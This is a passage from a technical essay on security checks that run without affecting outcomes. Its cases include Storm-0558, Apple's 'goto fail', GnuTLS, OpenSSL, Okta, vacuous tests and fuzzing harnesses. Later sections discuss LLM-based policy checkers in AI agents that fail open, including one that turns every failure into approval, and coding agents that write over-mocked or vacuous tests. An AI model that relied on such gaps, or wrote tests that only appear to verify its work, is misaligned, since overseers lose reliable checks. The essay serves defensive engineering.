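Microsoft mentions the gap in the library but says that the mail developers "incorrectly" assumed the library's checks were enough. The Board instead blames Microsoft for not updating the libraries, which its partners also used. *Storm-0558 Update*, by the cloud security company Wiz, supports the Board's emphasis, noting that any application that relied on the library alone risked accepting the wrong kind of key. The Board's diagnosis seems more useful, because other teams could easily have made the same assumption. The gap in the library lasted almost five years, and the mail service had the flaw for 6 to 18 months, depending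 on when in 2022 it switched.

A customer, the State Department, noticed the intrusion. It had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to watch a log of mailbox access. On 15 and 16 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual activity. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but they investigated and called Microsoft. The department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not discover until 26 June that the tokens had not come from its own identity system.

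Microsoft doesn't describe the mail team's tests, but a reasonable set could have passed. A valid business token would open the mailbox, as it should. The system would reject a token with a damaged signature, which would appear to confirm that validation works. Presenting a genuine consumer token for a business mailbox would have revealed the problem, but a developer who believed that the library handled this had little reason to try it.

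Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft revoked the stolen key, blocked the group's method and updated its token validation software. The new libraries check the kind of key automatically, as developers had assumed the old ones did. The Board concluded that without the validation error, the stolen key would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer.

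### One central check or checks beside the data

Programmers disagree about where to put these checks. One option is a central layer that every incoming request passes through, such as Next.js middleware. The other is to put a check next to each piece of data or each action, such as a Spring annotation on the method that changes an invoice.

The main argument for a central layer is that if every page needs its own login check, someone will eventually forget to add one. Next.js middleware runs on every page by default, and LogRocket's *Understanding Next.js middleware vulnerability* says programmers commonly put security checks there so that they don't have to repeat them. A central layer also gives a reviewer one place to look. Even Spring's documentation on method annotations warns that unannotated methods are unprotected, and recommends a central catch-all rule as a safeguard.

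The argument for local checks is that a central layer inspects requests, while the thing to protect is usually data. The layer has to recognize every form of address that leads to a page, and the 2026 flaws in Next.js and Spring show how easily it can miss one. It also lacks the information for many decisions. It can detect that a logged-in visitor wants an invoice, but usually not whose invoice it is. A check beside the data can compare the invoice's owner with the visitor, and it runs however the request arrived. Vercel itself advises against using middleware as the only protection for a page, and sites that checked the login again later were safe from the 2025 bypass.

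The Spring and Microsoft cases complicate the argument for local checks. Spring's annotations sit beside the code they protect, but they all depend on one shared search, and when that search failed, the local checks didn't run. Microsoft had left each application to check the type of key itself. The mail team didn't, so Microsoft moved the check into the shared library.

Published advisories probably make central layers look worse than they are. A flaw in a framework's central layer gets a CVE number, but a forgotten check on one company's own site usually doesn't, so the public record omits most of the failures that central layers prevent.

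Using both a central layer and a check beside the data seems best for anything valuable. The central layer can refuse anyone who isn't logged in by default, and the local check can decide whether a user may see a particular record. This takes extra testing because the local check sits idle behind a working central layer, so a team has to test it with that layer bypassed.

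## Checks that run but do not affect the outcome

A security check can run and still fail to stop a request that should be refused. The check may examine the wrong evidence, or the program may lose the refusal before any code acts on it. Both faults are hard to spot in logs because the checking function ran and returned a result.

### A repeated line in Apple's code

iPhones and Macs set up encrypted connections with a shared Apple library called Secure Transport. When a phone connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate containing its name and public key. In many connections it also sends a temporary key, with a signature made using the private key that matches the certificate. Certificates are public, so anyone can send a copy of the bank's. Only the signature proves that the server at the other end holds the private key.

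In February 2014 Apple fixed a bug that had made the library skip this signature check. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post by the browser engineer Adam Langley, traces the bug (CVE-2014-1266) to one repeated line. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```c
/* each step returns 0 if it succeeds */
if ((err = add_to_hash(server_random)) != 0)
    goto fail;
if ((err = add_to_hash(temporary_key)) != 0)
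    goto fail;
    goto fail;                /* the repeated line */
if ((err = finish_hash()) != 0)
    goto fail;
err = compare_signature();

fail:
    free_memory();
    return err;               /* 0 means a good signature */
```

The function needs a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, to compare with the signature. It never gets that far:

1. The function adds the temporary key to the hash. This succeeds, so `err` is 0.
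2. Because `err` is 0, the `if` skips the first `goto fail`.
3. The second `goto fail` looks as if it belongs to the same `if`, but C ignores indentation. Without curly braces an `if` governs only one statement, so the program always makes this second jump.
4. The code at `fail` cleans up after successful runs as well as failed ones. It returns `err`, which is still 0.

The caller used the result it received, but that result came from a hashing step, and the signature comparison never ran. Connections to legitimate servers still worked, so users had no failures to report. TLS 1.2, a newer version of the protocol, used a separate function without the repeated line, but that did not protect phones that also accepted older versions.

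### An error code that counted as "yes"

GnuTLS, an open-source library for the same kind of connection, released a fix for a similar flaw (CVE-2014-0092) ten days after Apple's. One of its functions checks whether a certificate's issuer is a certificate authority, an organisation entitled to vouch for websites. According to a comment in *lib/x509/verify.c*, the function returns true or false.

In C, 0 means false and every other number means true. The smaller functions that the checking function relied on used a different convention and returned a negative number when something went wrong. The checking function then cleaned up and passed that number to its caller. The security researcher Melissa Elliott explained to Threatpost that the caller then treated the error as "true". GnuTLS could therefore accept a specially made certificate that no trusted authority had issued, according to *CVE-2014-0092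 gnutls*, Red Hat's record of the bug (Hoger, 2014).

The check failed open by accident. When an error kept it from reaching a verdict, a mismatch between two return-code conventions caused the error to count as a pass. Mavrogiannopoulos (2014), *corrected return codes*, fixes this in GnuTLS by sending the error paths to a new label, `fail`, which sets the result to 0 before the cleanup.

The bug had been in GnuTLS since 2005, and at least 200 open-source packages used the library. Two collections of test certificates, one developed for the US Department of Defense, had missed it. They covered good certificates and ordinary bad ones, which GnuTLS handled correctly, but only a certificate that made the check itself fail partway could expose the bug. The code also looked right to a reader because functions elsewhere in the library normally returned negative error codes.

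Threatpost reported that the library's chief architect, who found the bug during an audit, wrote on the project's mailing list that only an audit could have caught it. That seems too strong, because a programmer could have tested the function on its own by forcing each function it calls to return an error, without a special certificate.

### A stricter check that erased a refusal

In OpenSSL, probably the best-known library of this kind, a refusal disappeared because someone added a check. OpenSSL has an optional strict mode for applications that want extra scrutiny of certificates. Version 1.1.1h, from September 2020, added a new test to it, which rejects certificates that spell out their own elliptic-curve parameters (settings for the mathematics behind the key). In outline, the code did this:

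```c
ret = issuer_is_authority(cert);      /* 0 means no */
if (strict_mode)
    ret = curve_is_acceptable(cert);  /* 1 means yes */
```

Both checks stored their result in `ret`. If the issuer was not a certificate authority, the first check set `ret` to 0, but the second check overwrote this with 1 if the curve was acceptable. An ordinary certificate holder could therefore, in principle, issue certificates for other people's websites, which the first check was meant to prevent.

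OpenSSL (2021) published the flaw as CVE-2021-3450, a week after engineers at the internet company Akamai reported it. Only applications that had turned on strict mode could be vulnerable. Most of those were still safe, because OpenSSL's standard connection routines check the issuer again when they confirm that the certificate suits its purpose. The flaw affected applications that had also removed or overridden that second check.

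The fix in *OpenSSL_1_1_1-stable update* (Caswell, 2021) runs the curve check only if the previous result was positive, so a later success can no longer overwrite an earlier failure. It also turns a negative result from the curve check into 0, which guards against the return-value confusion that affected GnuTLS.

### What would have caught "goto fail"

Apple has not explained how the repeated line got into its code or why nobody noticed. The bug first shipped in September 2012 and lasted 17 months, according to *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014). Programmers have argued about which safeguard should have stopped it.

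Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, puts negative tests first. He thinks developers of SSL/TLS libraries should keep a large set of bad certificates and connection attempts and confirm that the library rejects them all. A former Apple programmer he cites said the company relied too much on its staff using its own products. Everyday use would not have found this bug, because staff mostly connect to legitimate servers.

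Langley was more forgiving of the missing test because the fault lies deep in the exchange of messages that opens a connection. Testing for it requires a second implementation of the protocol that can send invalid messages. The Chromium browser project had one, but he could not recall a test for this exact case. Yet within about a day of Apple's patch, Langley had put together a test site that signed with the wrong key, which he offered to readers on ImperialViolet. This suggests that working out which invalid message to send is harder than producing it.

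Mike Bland, a former Google programmer, argues for a much smaller test. He moved the hashing steps into a separate function and wrote six test cases, one in which every step succeeds and five that each make a different step fail. Each of those five checks that the function returns the error from the failed step. If someone duplicates a `goto fail` before the last step, the function returns success without reaching the remaining steps, and at least one test case fails.

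Bland's test takes little effort and needs no second implementation, but it covers less than Wheeler's. It contains no forged signature, so it would still pass if a programmer deleted the signature comparison that follows the hashing. It also covers only one of the six copies of the same steps in Apple's file. Bland argues that programmers who have to write tests soon get tired of testing six copies and merge them into one. Apple's fix deleted the repeated line, left all six copies in place and added no test.

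A compiler could have found the bug without any test. Everything between the repeated line and the `fail` label was unreachable, so no input could make it run. Langley compiled a small program with the same fault in gcc and Clang using `-Wall`, which is supposed to turn on all the important warnings, and neither compiler gave a warning. Clang's separate option for unreachable code, `-Wunreachable-code`, did detect the fault.

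gcc accepted the same option and ignored it. Its developers had removed the feature because the warnings varied from one gcc version to the next, but kept accepting the option so that old build files would still work. Wheeler confirmed that version 4.8.3 gave no sign of this. A team that had turned the option on to catch this kind of mistake therefore had an inert control of its own. gcc 6 later added a warning for misleading indentation, partly in response to Apple's bug, and includes it in `-Wall`.

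Code coverage, a record of which statements ran during testing, would also have shown the unreachable lines. Wheeler points out that Apple did not need full coverage, since an unexpected drop after the change would probably have been enough. Coverage can reveal such lines without anyone having to think of an attack, but someone still has to ask why they never ran.

Langley and Wheeler expect more from code review than it achieved in this case. Langley was confident that two of his colleagues would have caught the line, and Wheeler thinks almost any manual review would have. Bland suspects the line came from merging two large sets of changes, which are tedious to inspect and easy to get wrong. Outsiders could also have reviewed the code, because Apple publishes it. According to a news report Wheeler cites, a line-by-line reading seems to have found the bug, but only after it had been on customers'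 phones for more than a year.

A warning about unreachable code would have missed the other two bugs, in OpenSSL and GnuTLS, because a suitable certificate could reach every relevant line. Full statement coverage would not have exposed the OpenSSL bug either, since a good certificate in strict mode runs both checks and correctly leaves `ret` at 1. Negative tests could have exposed all three bugs, but testing one ordinary bad certificate would have caught neither of these two. The OpenSSL bug required a test that combined a bad issuer with strict mode, and the GnuTLS bug required one that made the check itself fail.

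### A password that was never compared

In the Okta case, the comparison ran and the program acted on the result, but the comparison left out the password. Okta checks logins for other companies. Some customers keep their employees' passwords in their own directory, and Okta uses that directory to verify them. Okta also stored a value, called a cache key, from each successful login so that employees could still log in when Okta couldn't reach the directory.

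Okta made the cache key by joining the user's ID, username and password into one string and running it through bcrypt, a function that scrambles passwords so they are hard to recover. At the next login, it could repeat the calculation and compare the results, which should differ if the password was wrong.

Okta (2024) disclosed that, under certain conditions, someone could log in without the correct password if the username was longer than 52 characters. The company did not say why. Scott (2024) infers that the likely cause is bcrypt, which reads only the first 72 bytes of its input. If the ID takes up 20 of those bytes, a 52-character username fills the rest and bcrypt never reads the password, so any password gives the same result as the correct one. This would explain the limit in Okta's announcement.

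The practical risk was limited. An attacker could exploit the flaw only if an earlier successful login was in the cache. *Okta Discloses Authentication Bypass Bug Affecting 52-Character Usernames* (Apostol, 2024) adds that the directory connection had to be down. SANS's *NewsBites* (2024) reports that organisations using multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, were unaffected. The flaw lasted from 23 July to 30 October 2024, when Okta found it internally and fixed it the same day.

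A negative test with a wrong password and a username of ordinary length would have passed, because the password fell within the part of the input that bcrypt read. The programmer needed either a test with a very long username or a rule that rejected any input above 72 bytes. The cached path was probably also rarely used, since it mattered only when the directory was unreachable.

### Rules that an empty list satisfies

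Some checks pass when there is no evidence to examine. Hill, whose definition of a vacuous pass covers this case, gives the example of cosign, a tool for signing and verifying software. A developer can use cosign to attach signed statements, called attestations, to a program, such as a record of how it was built. A user can then use cosign to check whether the program has a valid attestation of a particular type.

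Before the fix for CVE-2022-35929, cosign's check for an attestation type could pass when the program had no attestation of that type, as long as some other attestation had a valid signature. Hill explains that cosign applied its type filter to the wrong thing. The software's supplier chooses which attestations to include, so they could pass the check by leaving out the one the user cared about.

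Zellic's *Authentication bypass*, a finding by a security firm that reviewed code for the Osmosis blockchain, describes a purer case. Osmosis let an account combine several ways of approving a transaction under an "all of" rule. In simplified form, the rule worked like this:

```python
def authenticate(request):
    for check in checks:
        if not check(request):
            return "rejected"
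    return "authenticated"
```

If `checks` is empty, the loop body never runs and the function returns "authenticated" for every request. Osmosis let users save an empty list. It also silently dropped any type of check it did not recognize, so a list could have entries in the settings but be empty when the program ran. If it dropped one of two checks, the account would need only one approval instead of the two its owner had asked for.

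The loop is logically correct. The statement "every check in the list approves" is false only if at least one check refuses. An empty list contains no check that could refuse, so the statement is true.

Logicians have a good reason to count "everyone on the list approves" as true when the list is empty. Suppose a list of approvers has two parts, A and B. "Everyone on the list approves" should mean the same as "everyone in A approves and everyone in B approves". If B is empty, the whole list is just A, so the statement about B has to count as true. Otherwise, an empty B could block a decision that every approver supported. Python follows the same convention, so `all([])` returns `True`.

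"At least one approves", by contrast, is false for an empty list, because nobody on it approves. A programmer who mistakenly leaves an "any of" rule empty therefore locks everyone out and hears about it quickly, while an empty "all of" rule lets everyone in. People who write "all of these must approve" nearly always mean that there is at least one check and that all of them approve, so the program has to enforce separately that the list contains at least one check. Zellic recommended rejecting empty lists and unknown types when someone adds a rule, and Osmosis Labs changed the code so that both kinds of rule must contain recognized checks.

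### Programs that ask a language model for a verdict

Some programs now use a language model to check whether an action is allowed. The model may return an unreadable answer or none at all, and the program must handle both cases.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied how 40 popular open-source AI agents handle model replies. They found 496 places where an agent calls a model and acts on the answer. In 50 of these, across 17 agents, the program uses the answer as a judgement or a gate.

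Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which ones should, so the group needed a separate list of requirements. They divided the work among AI agents that saw different material. One described what each model call was for, leaving out how the code handled it. Another read only that description and listed the checks each call needed. A third read only the code and listed the checks it contained, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements in all. Other people might still have drawn up slightly different requirements.

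The code checked something both before and after the call in 82% of the places, but only 5.3% met every requirement. Of the 1,697 unmet requirements, 146 (about 9%) came from fail-open handling, where the program substitutes a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. These occurred in 30 of the 40 agents. Fail-open handling accounted for 57 of the 130 cases (44%) in the worst category, where the code permits exactly what the requirement forbids.

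These figures cover every kind of model call, not just security checks, and many of the failures only lower the quality of the output. The researchers judged 23 of the 146 to be on an exploitable path. Enforcing the missing requirement would have made the attack harder in only one of those 23, and it would not have stopped that attack. Fail-open handling is common in these agents, but it was rarely the decisive flaw in an attack.

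A check that doesn't affect the outcome can still undo other protections. One coding agent has an optional policy checker that asks a model to approve or refuse each proposed action. The check could finish in six ways, and five of them allowed the action. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action if the checker had reported an error, but the checker turned every failure into an ordinary approval, so neither was triggered. In another agent, the policy check refused the action, but the code that carried out actions never read the decision.

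Weng and colleagues found that developers put more effort into recovering from bad answers than into rejecting them. Of the checks that ran after a model call, 557 extracted or tidied up the answer, 479 handled errors and retries, and only 114 compared the answer with a list or range of permitted values. This is understandable, since models often format their answers badly and an agent that stopped every time would be of little use.

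### Whether a control should fail open

The argument for failing open is that security checks often break for harmless reasons, such as a network fault or an overloaded server. If every such failure blocks the action being checked, a fault in one small component can stop a whole business. In a hospital, locking doctors out of patient records could do more harm than an intruder would. Equifax's traffic inspection failed open when its certificate expired, and customers' connections kept working.

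That example also shows the main objection, because nobody noticed the failure for months. If the inspection device had blocked the traffic instead, staff would probably have replaced the certificate the same day. Wheeler quotes a correspondent, Walt Sellers, who makes the same point about Apple's bug, that people complain when a control wrongly keeps them out but not when it wrongly lets them in.

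Wheeler recommends that programs assume failure until every check has succeeded. To do this, Apple's function would have needed a separate result that became "success" only after the signature comparison. Starting `err` at an error value would not have been enough, because each successful hashing step set it back to 0. With that separate result, the repeated line would have made the library reject good connections as well as bad ones, and Apple would have noticed before the release.

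The availability argument is reasonable when someone has compared the risks and deliberately chosen to fail open. It doesn't excuse the Apple, GnuTLS and OpenSSL bugs, where nobody had decided that an unverified certificate was better than a failed connection. Developers can handle a missing verdict deliberately only if the check reports it separately from "yes" and "no", which the coding agent's policy checker did not do. Weng and colleagues advise developers to fail closed on every path, which seems right as a default, especially for an agent that can ask its user when the checker has no answer. If an operator chooses to fail open, the control needs an alarm that goes off when it stops checking, since users are unlikely to report the failure.

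## What passing tests and code coverage show

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with what the programmer expects. A team that concludes from passing tests that a security control works is relying on three premises:

1. The test runs the control.
2. The control it runs is the one on the attack path in the deployed system.
3. The test would fail if the control did nothing.

If any of the three conditions is false, a passing test is poor evidence. The Flask test described earlier met the first and third but not the second, because browser requests never went through the login wrapper that the test called.

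Common tools measure the first premise automatically. The other two usually depend on someone thinking about how the test works.

### Three measures of code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that ran during testing. Take this permission check, from an invoicing service that several companies share:

```python
def may_delete(user, invoice):
    allowed = False
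    if user.is_admin and user.company == invoice.company:
        allowed = True
    return allowed
```

An application might let an administrator delete an invoice only if it belongs to the administrator's own company, and let no one else delete invoices at all. Three common coverage measures require different numbers of tests for this rule.

Statement coverage measures the share of statements that ran during testing. One test, in which an administrator deletes an invoice belonging to their own company, runs all four statements and gives 100% coverage, even though it never triggers a refusal.

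Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The `if` has two outcomes, so full coverage requires a second test in which the condition is false, such as one where the user is an ordinary employee of the same company.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, using two tests that differ only in that condition and have different results. The first two tests do this for `is_admin`. The company condition needs a third test, with an administrator from another company.

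| Test | Administrator? | Same company? | Expected result | Completes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | allow | statement coverage |
| 2 | no | yes | refuse | branch coverage |
| 3 | yes | no | refuse | MC/DC |

Suppose the programmer had typed `user.company == user.company`, which is always true. Tests 1 and 2 would pass with full branch coverage, and any administrator could delete any company's invoices. Test 3 would fail. Even without test 3, an MC/DC tool would report a gap, because no test could make the second condition false. Aviation guidelines require MC/DC for the most critical flight software, but web projects more often measure statement or branch coverage.

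Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the line that refuses a request never ran during the tests, no test has shown that the control can refuse one.

High coverage proves only that the lines ran at least once, in the build and with the settings the tests used. A test can run every line of `may_delete` without checking what it returns. Coverage doesn't show whether the calling code blocks the deletion when `may_delete` returns `False`, or whether another page deletes invoices without calling `may_delete`. It also can't reveal that a check is missing, because it only counts lines that exist.

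### Whether coverage predicts that tests find bugs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. According to Hill's summary, they generated 31,000 test suites for five systems. They measured each suite's effectiveness by its mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults it caught.

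Test suites with higher coverage did catch more faults, but much of the effect came from having more tests. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a summary of the study, the correlation dropped to between low and moderate once the researchers controlled for suite size. They concluded that coverage "should not be used as a quality target". The faults were artificial, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well coverage predicts whether a suite will find real bugs.

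Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, asked the same question about tests written by language models. They chose 318 Java methods that had each contained a known, real bug, and had 11 models write a total of 101,123 tests for the buggy and repaired versions.

Coverage was a useful signal for comparing models when they had seen correct code and the tests only had to catch bugs introduced later. In that setting, the number of tests mattered little. If the models had instead seen buggy code and the tests had to expose the existing bug, coverage was unreliable.

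A test for an inert control is normally in the second situation, because the fault is already in the code or its configuration when the model writes the test. If the model infers the expected behaviour from the code, it can write a test that checks for the wrong behaviour, and that test raises coverage as much as a good one. The experiment used ordinary functional bugs and models from 2025, so the problem may be larger or smaller for security controls and current models.

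### Tests that replace part of the system

Programmers often replace part of a system with a stand-in, commonly called a mock, so that a test runs quickly and gives the same result every time. A test of the page that deletes invoices might replace the permission service with a mock that always grants permission. The test then shows that the page deletes invoices for people with permission, but it would pass even with the real service switched off. If the mock denies permission instead, the test shows that the page blocks the deletion, but not that the real service would ever deny permission to anyone.

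*All Green, Still Broken* (Bilal and Mughal, 2026) examines how much a large set of such tests can miss. Bilal and Mughal built a web application that helps people find rental homes, using language models to screen listings and draft messages. Within six weeks, the application had 1,553 test cases, which every change had to pass before deployment, and they had made 252 bug fixes. Six of the bugs had passed the tests and reached users.

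They sorted the 252 fixes by keywords in the programmers' descriptions. They assigned 110 (44%) to four places where the code meets something it doesn't control, which they call seams:

- 35 concerned a user's interaction with several components that each worked separately.
- 29 appeared only in a running browser.
- 23 affected users in the second of the two countries that the application served.
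- 23 came from a local change that conflicted with a rule for the whole system.

At each point where components met, the tests of individual components used a stand-in. For example, they examined stored page text instead of running a browser, and they used the first country's settings. More tests of the same kind would have used the same stand-ins.

Two of the bugs involved checks. A validator still applied a rule from the first country and rejected a value that was valid in the second. A monitor compared the amount of incoming data with a fixed baseline, and raised a false alarm after the developers deliberately increased the amount. The monitor's tests passed because they were also written for the old baseline. Both checks were too strict, so people noticed the bugs. If the monitor's baseline had been wrong in the other direction, it would have raised no alarm during a real failure, and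 its tests would still have passed.

A quoting error that broke a form in the browser reached users twice. After the first fix, no test could catch the error if it returned, because the tests still didn't run a browser. Programmers changed a test file in 107 of the 252 fixes, but Bilal and Mughal point out that this doesn't show whether the new test is where the bug could return.

The 44% is a rough figure for one application. Bilal and Mughal consider it a lower bound, since fixes whose descriptions lacked the right keywords went into a general group. But it could also be too high, because a fix that mentions the browser may be for a bug that a component test could have caught. None of the six bugs that reached users let an attacker past a security control. Such a bug could reach users in the same way, though, since a test that uses a stand-in for a login service would miss faults in the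 real one.

To fix this, they treated a change as finished only after running the user's action in a real browser, and they tested pages as a user in the second country. They had always tested with their own account, which was in the first country.

### Tests that pass with nothing to check

The third premise can fail even if a test runs the right code in the right place. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a quality gate, an automated step that has to pass before a software release can go ahead. The gate checked releases of a system that looks for certain conditions in stored sensor readings. On one run, it passed in 48 seconds, even though one part ran neither of its two checks that the system stays silent when nothing is wrong, and another part ran only six of its eight checks.

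A database had not been set up in the test environment, so every check that needed it failed to run. In simplified form, the gate reached its verdict like this:

```python
finished = [c for c in checks if c.ran]
violations = [c for c in finished if c.found_problem]
passed = len(violations) == 0
```

The first line drops every check that failed to run. If none ran, `finished` is empty, so `violations` is empty too and the gate passes. A second rule, for consistency, had a similar flaw. It used a special value for "no answer" and passed unless the result was `False`, so it also passed when there was no answer.

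Nobody noticed the failure for about two weeks, partly because each earlier step had handled it reasonably. The setup step turned the database error into a warning and continued, and the affected checks were accurately marked "unavailable". The only outward sign was that the gate finished quickly, which people rarely report as a problem.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does:

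```python
if len(finished) < len(checks):
    verdict = "unable to determine"
elif violations:
    verdict = "violation"
else:
    verdict = "pass"
```

The next build failed with the same result, six checks out of eight, that had previously passed. It passed again once the developers had closed the gaps and all the checks ran. Six of the 11 tests they wrote for the new rule failed when run against the old one. Jeon recommends testing a gate with an input on which every check fails, because an input on which every check succeeds can't reveal this fault.

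The gate takes its expected number of checks from the list of check definitions, so the number rises when someone adds a definition. It would presumably fall when someone deletes one, so the gate would have no shortfall to report.

The repaired gate also doesn't test whether a check that runs is effective. In separate work on the same system, a detector cleared its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points. If the detector had stopped detecting anything, the gate would still have passed. Jeon keeps the system anonymous, so outsiders can't inspect it, and a single gate can't show how common the fault is.

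In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined tests only in their own software, which supervises AI agents. Of its 2,811 test functions, 14 had all their assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one) inside a loop over a collection that might be empty.

Some of the 14 were security tests. One looped over the registered tools to check that no tool available to an agent takes a file path. When Bhardwaj and colleagues disabled the code that registers tools, this test and two other security tests still passed, because there were no tools to check. Another test searched a directory for leaked passwords and keys, and passed if the directory was empty.

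The fourteen tests are about 0.5% of the total. As long as registration worked, the three security tests examined real tools and could have caught a bad one. They would have become vacuous if a later change had broken registration. However, the search covered only one pattern, so the software may contain other kinds of vacuous tests.

The pattern is easy to write and easy to overlook. One author wrote one of the 14 tests after spending the day fixing this type of fault elsewhere. The scanner built to find such tests initially missed a common variant, in which a test collects problems in a list and then asserts that the list is empty. The project's own tests now check that the scanner flags a deliberately vacuous example, so they fail if it stops working. The vacuous tests themselves can be fixed by adding an assertion that the collection being checked is not empty.

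### Counting only the code whose results a test checks

Ordinary coverage counts a statement as covered even if the test never checks the result. Hill cites an example from the software researchers David Schuler and Andreas Zeller, a parser whose tests ran 83% of its statements but checked none of the parsed results. *Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) proposes a stricter measure that counts a statement only if it influenced a value that a test checked. A tool finds these statements by tracing backwards from each assertion through the statements that produced the value, a technique called dynamic slicing.

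Suppose test 1 asserts that `may_delete` returns `True`. Tracing back from that result leads to the `return`, `allowed = True` and the `if`. It doesn't lead to `allowed = False`, because the later assignment overwrote that value. Statement coverage is 100%, but checked coverage is 75% because it excludes `allowed = False`, the default refusal. Without the assertion, checked coverage would be zero.

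In experiments on seven open-source projects, Schuler and Zeller found checked coverage to be "a sure indicator" of how well tests check results. Its main drawback is that it relies on dynamic slicing, which *State Field Coverage* (2025) notes takes a lot of computing. The idea is still in use. Kapfhammer, a software-testing researcher, uses the term "oracle gap" for code that tests run but no assertion checks, and has worked with colleagues on a tool to find it.

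Checked coverage helps with the third premise but not with the second. The Flask test would have scored well, because the login wrapper produced the redirect that the test checked.

### Fuzzing, and harnesses that miss their target

Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In the most common form, coverage guides the search:

1. Someone writes a harness, a small program that takes raw bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the code under test. Usually they also supply a few sample inputs.
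2. The fuzzer picks an input and changes it slightly.
3. It runs the harness on the changed input and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input as a possible bug. Tools called sanitizers make the program report memory errors that might not crash it otherwise.
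6. The fuzzer returns to step 2.

Fuzzing works very well for finding memory errors. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023.

Fuzzing is much less suited to finding inert controls. *Orion* (2025) explains that fuzzing finds problems through crashes, so it needs targets where errors cause visible failures. A permission check that lets in a stranger doesn't crash. Unless the programmer adds an assertion to the harness that strangers are refused, the third premise is false for that control, however long the fuzzer runs.

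A working control can also stop a fuzzer, because randomly changed inputs rarely pass strict validation. The code behind that validation may stay untested unless someone supplies suitable samples. *FuzzAgent* (2026) notes that coverage signals show whether a fuzzer reached a function, but not what is blocking the paths behind it.

The harness itself may be faulty. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, audited 586 harnesses in use at OSS-Fuzz and reported 53 as faulty, of which the projects' maintainers have confirmed 45. Some had run very little of the code they were meant to test. One for the image library OpenCV covered nearly 11 times as much code after it was repaired. A harness for OpenSSL had called functions in the wrong order, and once repaired it exposed a memory error more than 25 years old. Before the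 repairs, the absence of crashes had seemed to show that the code was sound.

Sheng and colleagues also had a language model write harnesses for 100 targets. Their system normally confirms that each harness reaches its target function. When they turned that step off, 12 harnesses compiled and ran but never reached their targets, and no other step detected the problem.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how a harness goes wrong. Its harnesses are for static analysis, which examines code without running it, but the same mistakes would matter in fuzzing. The paper's system, EVIDENT, checks automated warnings about Android device drivers, most of which are false alarms. A language model writes a harness around the suspicious code, and an analysis program checks whether the reported error can occur there. If it can't, EVIDENT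 dismisses the warning, which is safe only if the harness hasn't excluded the inputs or paths that cause the error.

The researchers saw three kinds of mistake:

- The harness narrowed the input. In one case the model correctly allowed an index to take any value, then added a bounds check before the call to the driver. The analysis covered only values that had passed this check, which was part of the harness and not of the driver.
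- The harness never reached the suspicious operation. In one case it built a data structure with the wrong layout, so the analysis stopped early. It ended normally and reported no alarm at an operation it had never examined.
- The harness skipped a step on the way. In one case the model left a function pointer empty. The driver took a fallback route and reached the suspicious operation without running the code that the warning was about.

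EVIDENT now checks for all three. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When the model could choose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system dismissed nine of the 40 real bugs, eight of them because the harness had restricted an input too much. Requiring the full range of input values reduced the number of dismissed bugs to one, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. The checks catch common mistakes but don't prove that a harness is faithful to the original program. One warning tool produced 39 of the 40 bugs, so the results might differ with other tools.

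Narrowing the input is a particularly awkward mistake when testing a security control, because a harness or test that cleans up its input before the call can perform the check that the real program lacks.

### Tests written by coding agents

A coding agent can write a control, write its test and revise both until the test passes. Research from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to each of these steps.

Often no test runs the agent's code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) found that, of the agent submissions that changed a project's code, 49.6% also changed its tests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. When agents submitted tests with their code, the tests raised coverage in 35.9% of the Java submissions and 22.5% of the Python ones. People may not do much better, since *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports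 that 42.9% of submissions with a detectable agent include tests, compared with 40.0% of those without one.

Agents also seem to add mocks more often than other committers do, which weakens the second premise. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits (recorded changes) from 2025 in 2,168 projects with configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents overwhelmingly used plain mocks, while other committers also often used fakes, which are simplified but working versions of the real component.

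Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "stub", and a manual check of 100 commits confirmed 94. They didn't judge whether each mock was reasonable, so the study shows only that agents use more mocks, not whether they use too many. Some of the "other" commits probably involved AI help that left no trace, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

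Testing with a stand-in can also hide a security fault more directly. A later audit of the *Bounded Loops* software found a test of a platform's installation policy that "asked a stub", in the words of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The test confirmed what the stand-in returned about the policy and never consulted the platform.

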